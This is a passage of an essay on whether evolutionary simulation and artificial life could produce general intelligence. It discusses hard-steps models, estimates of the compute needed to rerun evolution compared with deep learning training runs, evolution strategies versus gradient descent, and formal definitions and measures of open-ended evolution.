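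Whether the effect completely cancels the evidence depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms; if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. One of these people knows the set-up and learns that her room is among the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from all the people who exist. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads and had a one in a hundred chance if it landed tails, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that her existence is evidence that many people exist. That made tails a hundred times as likely as heads before she knew her room number, so the two factors cancel and the odds are even again.

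Under the first assumption, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how hard it was, but under the second it is strong evidence that it was easy. If easy evolution would fill the universe with 10^1000 times as many observers, then our existence makes easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely, which outweighs any biological evidence to the contrary. But the second assumption also implies that anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Few people would want to base a research programme on that, so it is safer to adopt the first assumption and look for evidence that selection effects can't explain away.

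Convergent evolution is evidence about how improbable the steps to intelligence were. Selection guarantees that humans will find every necessary step in their own ancestry, but it doesn't guarantee that the same step happened twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Intelligence also evolved separately in elephants and in crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. The evolution of clever animals from ancestors with wormlike nervous systems therefore can't be very improbable, at least on Earth.

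Shulman and Bostrom note limits to what this shows. An octopus brain may work in a way that evolution could never have developed into anything like a human one, just as a chess program can beat every human at chess and be useless for anything else. All these animals also inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, whose own evolution may have involved luck. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lineages but always used the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the common ancestor already had. No other living species has reached the human level, which might be because the final steps are hard, or because the first species to get there takes over the planet and prevents a second from doing so.

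In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than any star lasts, and that Earth is a rare exception. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, it should have appeared on Earth much sooner. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an odd coincidence between biology and astrophysics. Carter attributed the slowness to "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the time available.

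In this model, the chance of completing n hard steps within a time t grows as t^n. So among the few planets that complete them all, the share that finish within a fraction f of the available time is f^n. Earth has used about 4.5 billion of an estimated 5.6 billion habitable years, or 80%. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would finish this early, compared with 21% for seven steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred. Earth's history is therefore compatible with a handful of hard steps but not with hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom add that the model allows, with high confidence, at most one hard step in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

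Biologists and geologists joined this argument late. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, examined the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animal bodies made of many cells, and *Homo sapiens*. Supporters of the model consider these improbable largely because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give other reasons why an event might look unique. Later instances may have died out without a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* captured a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago, more than 900 million years after the capture that led to all plants, and biologists know of only three such amoeba species. If they had lived and died a billion years ago, nobody would know that such a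 capture had happened twice. The first instance can also prevent later ones by filling the niche or by destroying the conditions that made it possible, as oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the atmosphere in which life began.

Instead of hard steps, Mills and colleagues propose that environmental conditions held evolution back for much of its history. Complex cells and animals needed an environment that the early Earth didn't offer, and they appeared once it did. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a refutation of it. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet caused long delays but still holds that some steps were improbable. For example, photosynthesis that releases oxygen existed hundreds of millions of years before oxygen built up in the air. Once Watson allows for such delays, the model suggests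 two or three hard steps, and his strongest candidates are that kind of photosynthesis and the complex cell.

Most of these candidate hard steps needn't worry a programmer. A simulation can supply energy directly, so it doesn't need photosynthesis or have to wait for oxygen, and it can begin with programs that already copy themselves and have neural networks for brains. The worrying candidate is the last step, from clever animals to people, which appears on all eight of the lists of hard steps that Mills and colleagues compiled. They have some doubts that it was hard, because tool use, problem solving and social learning all exist in other species, and other human species may have been on the same path before ours displaced them. Still, the evidence that evolution wasn't lucky is good up to animals like crows and octopuses, but thin for the step from clever animals to people.

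### Searching for a learner or designing one

Even if evolution found intelligence easily, engineers may have no reason to copy its method. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), distinguishes an outer algorithm, which searches, from the inner algorithm it finds. In nature, these were natural selection and the brain. Byrnes doubts that anyone will get general AI by leaving the main design work to an outer search and then trying to understand the result. People who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied how animals fly, learned some aerodynamics and tested their designs, rather than breeding generations of candidates.

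Byrnes's more interesting reason is that a search suits programs that need little computation, because it has to run its candidates over and over, and is worth the trouble only if the program is too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it runs in a fraction of a second and contains a great deal of detail about the shapes and colours of trucks. Search is a poor fit for a learning algorithm, which may need weeks on a supercomputer before anyone can tell how well it works, and which rests on a few general principles that people can work out for themselves. Byrnes therefore compares the human genome to the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run, with the engineers doing the work that evolution did.

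Clune expects learned algorithms to replace hand-made learning algorithms, as learned features replaced hand-made ones in computer vision. Byrnes replies that automated searches for learning algorithms have only adjusted a few settings inside designs that people made. LLMs complicate his case because they can pick up an unfamiliar task from what they read during a session, using a procedure that gradient descent found and nobody wrote. Byrnes acknowledges that GPT-3 did something of the sort but doubts that it is the right kind of learning for general AI. That doubt is harder to sustain now that models can work out the rules of most ARC-AGI-3 environments by acting in them, as they could by 2026. But this gives little support to artificial life, because the search that found the procedure was a training run on human text, designed by people.

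Byrnes's objection is about what engineers are likely to do, and it is strongest if "better" means sooner or cheaper. It is weaker if the aim is novelty, because engineers can't design a learner that no engineer would have thought of.

### The bill for a billion years

Clune concedes that natural evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". Others have tried to quantify it, usually by estimating how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations on real numbers) it would take to imitate every nervous system that ever lived.

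Shulman and Bostrom leave bacteria and the evolution of cell chemistry out of their estimate, because computers run on electricity and don't need a metabolism. They start with the 10^19 insects alive at any time and give each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. This is a generous figure, since most small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Another factor of ten covers all other animals. Humans before agriculture add very little, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in total. Simulating one neuron for one second takes as little as 1 to 10 FLOP in the most abstract models, about 1,000 in a very simple model of a single neuron, 1.2 million in an electrically realistic one, and up to ten thousand times more than that in the most detailed.

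They calculate that a computer would need to run at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second to simulate a billion years of this in one year. Over a year, which has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, those speeds add up to totals of 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The lower figure seems to be a mistake. Simulating 10^25 neurons at one FLOP per second each, a billion times faster than real time, would take 10^34 FLOP per second, which is a thousand times their figure and brings the total to 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

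That correction brings the low end close to the best-known estimate, which Ajeya Cotra made for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used several biological reference points to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that would transform the world. One of these, the evolution anchor, is the computing done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Nervous systems go back roughly 10^16 seconds. The typical ancestor over that time was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and about 10^21 such creatures were alive at once. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

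Cotra gave this anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast. She focused mostly on the compute needed to scale up existing kinds of neural network, with median estimates from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. Even these estimates now look too cautious as a guide to dates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits the report with foreseeing the AI boom but considers its central date for general AI, in the 2050s, no longer plausible. If deep learning produces general AI earlier than Cotra expected, the evolution anchor will be just as large but less relevant to predicting when general AI will appear.

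Sempere objects that the anchor counts the computation needed to simulate brains but leaves out their environment. A program that reruns evolution must also compute what the creatures see, touch and eat, just as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays Go, needs a board as well as a network. Nobody knows how rich a world has to be before intelligence can evolve in it. Sempere puts the video game Minecraft at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, which is trivial on this scale, and at the other extreme mentions a £1.2 billion supercomputer used only to simulate the atmosphere. The anchor is still useful if simulating the world takes 10% as much computation as simulating the brains, but it is worthless if the world takes ten billion times as much.

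If the simulated world gets the same 10^25 FLOP per second as the brains, the total only doubles. Spread over the Earth's surface, about 5 × 10^14 square metres, the world's share is 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per square metre, enough to run four copies of Minecraft on every plot of ten metres by ten. That seems ample for creatures the size of a dog, but it leaves only 10,000 FLOP per second for the surroundings of each worm, which is very little if what happens to worms matters.

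Shulman and Bostrom also noted this problem. Natural selection took place in a physically realistic world that already existed, while a programmer has to use computing power to simulate one. They doubt that realism is necessary, and think that an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. Evolving robots in the real world would avoid the need for simulation, but might take millions of years because robots can't live faster than real time.

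### A worked example

Real simulations are tiny by comparison. One that Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, ran without any objective can hold more than 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network of 10,000 to 25,000 weights, for 2 million time steps. In a simple network each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per step. With the larger networks throughout, the neural computation is:

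60,000 agents × 25,000 weights × 2 FLOP × 2,000,000 steps = 6 × 10^15 FLOP

Nvidia's H100 chip can do up to about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so this is about six seconds of arithmetic, but the largest worlds took about ten hours on one H100. Some of the difference comes from moving data. Every agent has its own weights, so the chip has to fetch about 3 gigabytes of them at each step, which takes half an hour over the whole run even at full memory speed. Much of the rest presumably went on simulating the world itself, with its flowing water, growing food, collisions, births and deaths, and on ordinary inefficiency. Here, at least, Sempere's worry was justified, because the brains accounted for a small part of the running time. That share would grow with bigger brains, which need more computation without adding to the work of simulating the terrain.

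In deep learning, Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest of known size, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models may well have used more.

| Computation | Total FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Brains in the worked example | 6 × 10^15 | 80 billion times smaller |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Cotra's medians for a scaled-up network | 10^31 to 10^38 | 20,000 to 200 billion times larger |
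| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 200 trillion times larger |
| Shulman and Bostrom's range, as published | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 | 600 billion to 6 × 10^24 times larger |

The comparison with the first row is slightly unfair because the simulation also had to run a world. But even if we count everything the chip could have done in ten hours, about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, Grok 4 still used some 14 million times as much compute. Bejjani and colleagues describe their worlds and populations as much larger than anyone had previously attempted. So comparisons between the achievements of artificial life and deep learning are between a method that has had almost no resources and one that has had enormous resources. ALife researchers can fairly complain about this, though their complaint would be stronger if there were evidence that their simulations keep improving as they grow, as language models did.

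More money would not close the gap to the anchor any time soon. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it would take some twenty years to get from Grok 4 to 10^41 FLOP, but the growth depends partly on spending more each year, which cannot continue indefinitely. Shulman and Bostrom reported in 2012 that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. If only the hardware improved, at that rate, reaching 10^41 FLOP would take almost a century. Both figures assume that simulating evolution on one Earth would be enough. If intelligence evolved here partly by luck, the computing needed would rise in proportion to how unlikely that was.

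### One score, or a slope for every weight

The figures so far are counts of the operations in evolution's search. Search methods also differ in how much information they gain from each operation, and mutation is usually at a disadvantage here.

Backpropagation's backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forward, and it gives a slope for every weight, however many there are. A mutation changes some or all of the weights at random, and the network then has to run again to test whether it does better, which gives only a single number. To get the slopes for a network with 25,000 weights from such trials, an experimenter would have to run 25,000 of them, changing one weight each time.

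Evolution can work without the slopes, since it only has to find a change that helps, but this also gets harder as networks grow. In the simplest case, the error is shaped like a round bowl, with one dimension for each of the network's N weights. If the network is at distance R from the bottom, the error is R². A step of length s changes the error by s² − 2Rsc, where c is the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of the bottom. Gradient descent computes that direction, so c is 1, and a step of length R reaches the bottom at once. For a random step in many dimensions, c is typically about 1/√N in size, and half the time it is negative and the step increases the error. When c is positive, the best step length is R/√N, which reduces the error by R²/N. A typical successful mutation of that length therefore removes 1/25,000 of the error in a network with 25,000 weights, and a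 billionth of it in a network with a billion weights.

Real error surfaces aren't round bowls, and gradient descent never reaches the bottom in one step. Even so, evolution's disadvantage tends to grow with the size of the network, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to evolve large brains. Evolution has even less information to work with in an ecological simulation. An agent lives through thousands of steps and either leaves descendants or doesn't, partly by luck, and nothing records which weights contributed to the result.

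A great advantage of mutation is that it doesn't need gradients. Backpropagation requires a smooth chain of cause and effect from every weight to the score, and a predator or a new connection in the network breaks that chain. Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty because its reward usually comes from a world that the algorithm can't differentiate, so it has to estimate how to improve from many noisy attempts. Evolution therefore competes much better with reinforcement learning than with ordinary gradient descent.

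Evolution strategies are a family of evolutionary algorithms that approximate a gradient without a backward pass. They make many slightly altered copies of a network, score each copy, and then move the original in the direction of the average alteration, giving more weight to those that scored better. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu and colleagues used this method to fine-tune LLMs with billions of weights, which most researchers had for years assumed could not work. They used only about thirty altered copies in each round and got better results than standard reinforcement learning on their test tasks.

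The reasoning about the bowl implies that thirty copies should be far too few. They were probably enough because pretraining had already brought the models to a place where many different small changes improve the score, so the search didn't need to find one direction among billions. If that's right, the result depends on an earlier and far larger search by gradient descent. It also depends on an objective, since somebody has to score the copies, which don't live or reproduce in a world. The result is good evidence that mutation can be a practical way to train an existing model, but we can't infer much from it about whether mutation could build one from nothing.

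*When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) examines a different strength, the ability to build on earlier skills. Its tasks come in levels. In one, a network has to determine whether a set of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. It starts with two digits and gets another each time it succeeds, so it can reuse its solution to one level as part of the next. In a harder version, the network has to learn new logical operations while still performing all the old ones. In other tasks, simulated robots have to pass a series of waypoints in a maze or run over obstacles that get higher.

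The evolutionary methods often beat PPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, which transferred its skills poorly. One of the best was NEAT, an algorithm that starts with a minimal network and lets mutation add nodes and links as well as change weights. HyperNEAT, which evolves a small network that generates the weights of a larger one, was good at escaping dead ends but bad at transfer. Many of the advantages disappeared when the researchers kept the task the same but gave the robot a more complicated body. That fits the arithmetic above, since evolution has to get more right at once in a body with more joints, although other explanations are possible. The tasks are also very small by the standards of deep learning. Within those limits, the study supports the claim that evolution can do better where the structure of the network matters and each skill builds on the last. These conditions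 are close to those of continual learning, which critics consider a weakness of deep learning.

### How much of history can engineers skip?

The standard reply to these large numbers is that nobody would rerun evolution as it happened. Natural selection had no goal of producing intelligence, and most of it acted on other traits. Shulman and Bostrom list some of the waste. Immune systems and parasites have been in an arms race for hundreds of millions of years. The same lethal mutations keep recurring, because evolution keeps no record of past failures. In a very dangerous environment, selection may not favor a bigger brain, since it takes energy and time to grow and its owner will probably die before benefiting from it. Lineages get stuck with designs that a person would see how to improve. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, and could give the creatures a series of gradually harder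 intelligence tests.

All of this is reasonable, and the savings must be large, but nobody knows how large. Shulman and Bostrom write that they could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubt that this would be enough to rescue the argument. Savings of 5 orders would reduce Cotra's anchor from 10^41 to 10^36 FLOP, which is 2 billion times Grok 4's training run. Savings of 10 orders would reduce it to 10^31 FLOP, or 20,000 times Grok 4's run. To fit the whole search into a run of Grok 4's size, engineers would need to save about 14 orders of magnitude.

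If the savings were 25 orders of magnitude, the total would be 10^16 FLOP, hardly more than the neural computation in the worked example. Bejjani and colleagues ran that simulation, and its agents learned to look for food and attack one another. This shows that replacing the natural world with a simple one doesn't automatically produce savings on that scale. It doesn't prove that such savings are impossible, because the researchers were studying ecology and did nothing to select for intelligence.

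The shortcuts meant to make this approach feasible also weaken the argument for it. Clune is certain because evolution worked, but it worked as a full process, on a whole planet, over a billion years. Any part that an engineer removes might have been necessary. Parasites, for instance, kept changing the problem that their hosts had to solve, even though they look like a waste of selection. Clune himself treats it as an open scientific question which features of natural evolution a computationally feasible version would have to keep.

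The most valuable shortcuts have a further drawback for artificial life in particular, because they give the search an objective, either directly through a series of intelligence tests or indirectly through a world built to reward abstract reasoning. The more an engineer steers the search towards intelligence, the more it resembles an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, which has to compete with gradient descent at improving a score. An ecological simulation with no objective avoids that competition but loses most of the savings from the shortcuts.

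## What open-ended evolution means and how it can be measured

Advocates of ecological simulations hope that a world without an objective will keep producing new forms, some of them clever. The third premise of the argument for artificial life is that evolution in software can be open-ended in this way. Testing that premise requires a definition of "open-ended", and López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* that researchers still disagree on one.

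All the definitions of open-ended evolution are modeled on life on Earth. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) uses the term for life's continuing creative productivity. Change alone is not enough, since the number of farmers in the 1987 grid world of farmers and nomads could rise and fall with the seasons forever without anything new appearing. Randomness is not enough either, because television static never repeats but is always the same sort of thing.

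Rising complexity is harder to separate from open-endedness, and some researchers equate the two. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) defines a system as open-ended if, for every time t, there is a later time t′ at which its complexity is greater. A stronger version adds that complexity must not drop significantly along the way. Whether a system meets these definitions depends on how complexity is measured. A common measure is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. By that measure, a string of random digits is about as complex as a string of its length can be, so a machine that printed longer and longer random strings would count as open-ended. The paper's main results therefore require a measure that gives random numbers a low score. Other definitions leave out complexity, so a system can be open-ended even if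 its products stay simple.

### Surprising, but not for long

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. A system S produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃, …, such as organisms, scientific papers or game strategies. After seeing the first t artifacts, an observer O has a statistical model of the system, X̂ₜ, and uses it to predict a later artifact, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures the error in that prediction. E[…] is the average over any randomness in how the artifacts are produced.

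The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here the observer stops learning at time t. Whichever later artifact one picks, an even less predictable one comes after it.

The system is learnable if, for every T and every t and t′ with t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is learnable if seeing more of the artifacts that came before a given one always improves the observer's prediction of it. A system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student following another laboratory's papers. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading each paper helps them predict the next.

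A loss of T − t satisfies both inequalities. After 10 artifacts, the loss is 10 for artifact 20 and 20 for artifact 30, and after 15 artifacts the loss for artifact 20 has fallen to 5. But a dull system has exactly these losses if its artifacts are the running total of repeated coin tosses, with one added for heads and one subtracted for tails. The best forecast of any later total is the current one, and its average squared error is the number of tosses in between, T − t. So the definition excludes plain static but, taken literally, admits noise that accumulates. Hughes and colleagues suggest that in practice it may help to subtract an estimate of pure chance from the loss. That would exclude the coin-toss totals, but it isn't part of the formal definition.

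Because no experiment can check every future artifact, the definition also has a finite version, in which a system is open-ended up to some time horizon.

### Going on without repeating

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016), Adams, Zenil and colleagues define unbounded evolution and innovation without relying on an observer. They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment" that acts on it, then compare the organism with an equivalent one in isolation.

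An organism made of three bits, each 0 or 1, has eight possible states. If a fixed rule determines each state from the one before, the organism must return to an earlier state within eight steps and then repeat the same cycle. A counter that goes from 000 through 001 and 010 up to 111, then back to 000, takes the full eight steps. If the environment sometimes changes the rule so that the counter runs backwards, the state 010 might lead to 011 on one visit and to 001 on the next. The organism still has only eight states, but their sequence can continue past eight steps without repeating.

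By this definition, an organism's evolution is unbounded if its states or its rules take longer to repeat than 2^w steps, the maximum for an isolated organism of w bits. Adams and colleagues also require innovation, meaning a sequence of states that no isolated organism could produce. The counter meets this requirement too, because under a fixed rule 010 always leads to the same state.

Adams and colleagues tested the idea on rings of three to seven cells, with three mechanisms for changing the rule. The change depended on the states of both the organism and the environment, on the environment alone, or on random noise. Between three cells and seven, the share of sampled runs that passed rose from 0.02% to about 1% with the first mechanism, but fell from 42% to about 0.7% with the second and from 7% to about 0.0005% with the third. They conclude that only the first mechanism continues to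 work as organisms grow, which is interesting because living things also change the rules they live by.

The results are less encouraging for the definition as a test of open-endedness, because a three-cell organism can meet it, and so can noise. The word "unbounded" also overstates what the definition requires. In the case where only the environment changed the rule, the environment had eight cells. Together with a three-cell organism, that makes 2^11, or 2,048, possible patterns, so the pair must eventually repeat as well.

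The test is hard to apply to anything larger, because the isolated organism might take longer than the age of the universe to repeat. Adams and colleagues propose using innovation as a substitute, but more than 99% of their runs with noise or a one-way environment were innovative. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot that sets its own goals in an office building. In *PEPA*, they argue that it meets the criterion if it generates an endless series of different goals and never follows the same path twice. The second condition may demand little, since a leaf blowing around a car park also meets it.

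### Always something useful to learn

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that an agent can keep producing things that are novel and learnable without getting better at anything, which the coin-toss total also illustrates. They want a definition that counts only useful information, and develop it for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an uncertain reward, like a gambler choosing among slot machines.

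Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment, A for the agent's action and ρ for a level of average reward. The "bit-equivalent" of ρ is

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average

where I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, or roughly how much the agent must know about the facts to choose that well. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T steps, grows at least in proportion to T.

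With eight slot machines, useful information runs out quickly. Naming the best of eight takes three bits, and once the gambler knows which it is, learning its payout more precisely won't earn more money. Even infinitely many machines aren't enough if their payouts are unrelated, because the bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of T.

Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that passes, the "insatiable linear bandit". It amounts to an infinite row of switches, each with a hidden value. The values average −1, but about one in six is positive. At each step the agent turns on any finite number of switches and sees only their total value, plus noise. The agent can always earn more by finding more switches with positive values.

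Only this definition requires improvement, but it also requires a reward, which an ecological simulation doesn't have. An experimenter could count offspring as the reward, but the switches keep their values while the agent learns, whereas an organism's rivals evolve along with it.

### Counting what lasts

In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) introduced the best-known procedure for assessing a simulation from its recorded data. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) turned it into a test in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. Both are based on the idea that a useful innovation persists while a useless one usually disappears.

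The researcher first decides what the system's components are, such as genotypes or families of species. Each component gets a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which it exists. If four genotypes are alive, with counters at 1, 3, 4 and 12, then diversity is 4, total activity is 20 and mean activity is 5. New activity is the sum of the counters in a band just high enough to suggest that a component is useful, divided by diversity. For a band from 2 to 5, it is (3 + 4)/4, or 1.75.

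Some components last through luck, so the researcher also runs a "neutral shadow", a copy with the same number of births, deaths and mutations, in which chance decides who reproduces and who dies. Only activity above the shadow's level is evidence of adaptation. Long-term trends then put the system in one of three classes:

| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
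|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Any neutral shadow |
| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, a simulated world of fighting, trading and mating agents, at some settings |
| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record since the Cambrian period |

"Unbounded" means growing at least in proportion to time. The evidence that evolution in the fossil record is unbounded comes from two catalogues, one of 7,111 families of all kinds and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. The fossil record has no shadow model to be compared with, so Bedau and colleagues argue instead that badly adapted families would rarely last long enough to leave fossils. They also acknowledge that recent rocks supply more fossils than old ones, which would make diversity appear to grow even if it didn't. The fossil record is the one clear example of unbounded evolution, but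 it is less secure than the table suggests.

After his simulated world, Geb, passed the test, Channon identified two flaws in it in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*. The shadow drifts away from the real population over time, so it gradually stops being a fair comparison. Channon's version of the test also accepts unbounded mean activity, which a single component that never dies can produce in a system of limited diversity. He therefore reset the shadow to match the real population every thousand steps and looked at the median activity as well as the mean, and Geb passed again.

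### Five hard cases

Most of the definitions rule out a noise generator, as they should. A viewer soon learns how static behaves, and after that later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so static doesn't meet the novelty criterion. Switching repeatedly to random channels would surprise the viewer again, but earlier channels don't help predict the next, so the sequence doesn't meet the learnability criterion. Activity statistics reject noise because its chance components last no longer than those in the shadow model. The non-repetition test can accept noise, since true noise need never repeat.

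Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself, as one of their main positive examples of open-endedness. The artifacts are its successive strategies. Experts found its moves surprising, and people have improved their results against it by studying its play. But an oracle that already knew perfect play would never be surprised, and an average player would eventually stop learning from AlphaGo. Go also has a finite number of strategies, so by Zhu and Van Roy's reasoning the useful information must eventually run out, though too far in the future to matter in practice.

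Earth's biosphere has kept producing new forms with no clear sign of saturation, and López-Díaz and colleagues call it "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales. The qualification is necessary because the planet is finite and no fossil record can show that evolution will produce new forms forever.

Human technology is usually counted as open-ended too, and *Open-endedness in synthetic biology* includes science, art and fiction. According to Hughes and colleagues, technology's open-endedness depends on people compressing knowledge enough to retain it. A person reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order would find it open-ended until their memory was full. After that, they might forget what a derivative is and find the chain rule harder to follow, so Wikipedia would no longer meet the learnability condition. According to *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), activity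 statistics don't distinguish between innovations in culture that build on earlier ones, those that only recombine them, and those that do neither. That makes it hard to tell how a culture became open-ended.

The last case is a language model sampled forever. Hughes and colleagues say that it isn't open-ended for any observer who can model its training data, because that data is fixed and the output will eventually stop surprising the observer, as the static does. No person could learn that much, so it might seem open-ended to a human reader for a very long time. The non-repetition test gives a similar answer for a different reason. If the model reads a limited stretch of text and always picks the most likely next token, it is a large version of the three-bit counter and must eventually loop. Choosing tokens at random prevents the loop, but only by adding noise.

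This verdict is compatible with the new mathematics that models produced in 2026, because a fixed source can hold a great deal that nobody has seen before and still run out. The verdict does not cover a model that developers keep retraining, or one that uses an outside check to build on its own results.

### Who chooses what to count, and who watches

All these measures require someone to decide in advance what to look at, although an open-ended system is supposed to produce things that nobody anticipated. Bedau and colleagues call this the "emergence problem" because counters attached to known components can't directly record a new kind of component. López-Díaz and colleagues add that researchers choose components arbitrarily, and that an old component can take on a new function without the counters registering it. For Geb, Channon chose to count parts of the rules that build each agent's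 neural network, because harmless mutations would have made whole genomes look new all the time. This choice was sensible, but it limited diversity, so Geb could pass only if mean activity grew. Hughes and colleagues face the same problem because the observer's loss function determines which features of an artifact matter.

Bedau and colleagues reply that large innovations usually leave traces at several levels. For instance, a count of cell types would have shown a burst of activity when multicellular life began. This is convincing for major transitions but less so for subtle ones. *TerraLingua* (2026) offers a newer answer, using a separate LLM to study a simulated society of LLM agents. This "AI Anthropologist" reads the records afterwards and describes what appeared, without influencing events, so nobody has to list the interesting things beforehand. But it learned what is worth noticing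 from human text, so it could still overlook something truly alien, which is what many ALife researchers hope to find.

Another objection to an observer-relative definition is that two people could watch the same simulation, disagree about whether it is open-ended, and both be right. Hughes and colleagues answer that the claim becomes objective once the observer is fixed, and that an experimenter can measure how well that observer predicts what the system will produce. For AI, they prioritize human observers because people want results that are useful to people. Their answer seems fair, provided that anyone who calls a system open-ended also names the observer.

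They also suggest that all reasonable observers might agree if their predictions came close to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours the shortest. That could be a problem for artificial life, because a closed simulation is a computer program. With enough data, an ideal predictor would work out the program, and little in the simulation would surprise it after that. The observers would then agree that no closed simulation is open-ended. Advocates of artificial life are therefore better off relying on human observers, whose ability to predict is limited.

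### Open-ended but mindless

None of these definitions includes memory, planning or problem solving. The coin-toss total satisfies both of Hughes and colleagues' inequalities, the three-bit counter can pass the non-repetition test, and the insatiable bandit offers endless useful information about switches. Geb passed the activity test with at most 400 agents, whose neural networks had no more than 20 nodes. In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Taylor (2020) discusses a simple program by Arend Hintze that reportedly satisfies every requirement proposed by then. Hintze concluded that researchers should concentrate on defining complexity and diversity properly.

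Better definitions would exclude some of these cases, but the gap between open-endedness and intelligence would remain, because a system can produce new things forever without producing every kind of thing. The even numbers, for example, go on forever but never include seven. Hughes and colleagues point out a similar weakness in self-play at Go. Self-play had produced a long run of novel and learnable strategies, but researchers found that reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, could still be beaten by strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

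Intelligence doesn't require open-endedness either. The language models of 2024 were not open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, and an AI-generating algorithm of the kind Clune proposed could stop producing anything new once it had built a machine that met its goal.

Open-ended evolution would keep a simulated world producing new forms, but it wouldn't by itself favour intelligent ones. Life on Earth existed for some three billion years before anything had a nervous system, and plants and fungi have gone on evolving without one. For evolution to favour intelligence, greater intelligence must keep helping the simulated world's inhabitants to survive and reproduce.

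## What evolutionary simulations have produced

Greater intelligence would have been of little use in the first simulated worlds to attract wide attention, because short programs reproduced faster than long ones and exploiting a neighbour was often the best strategy. Later worlds rewarded logic, arithmetic or finding food, and their inhabitants got better at them. What each simulation produced therefore depended heavily on what its designers built into it.

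### Tierra's parasites

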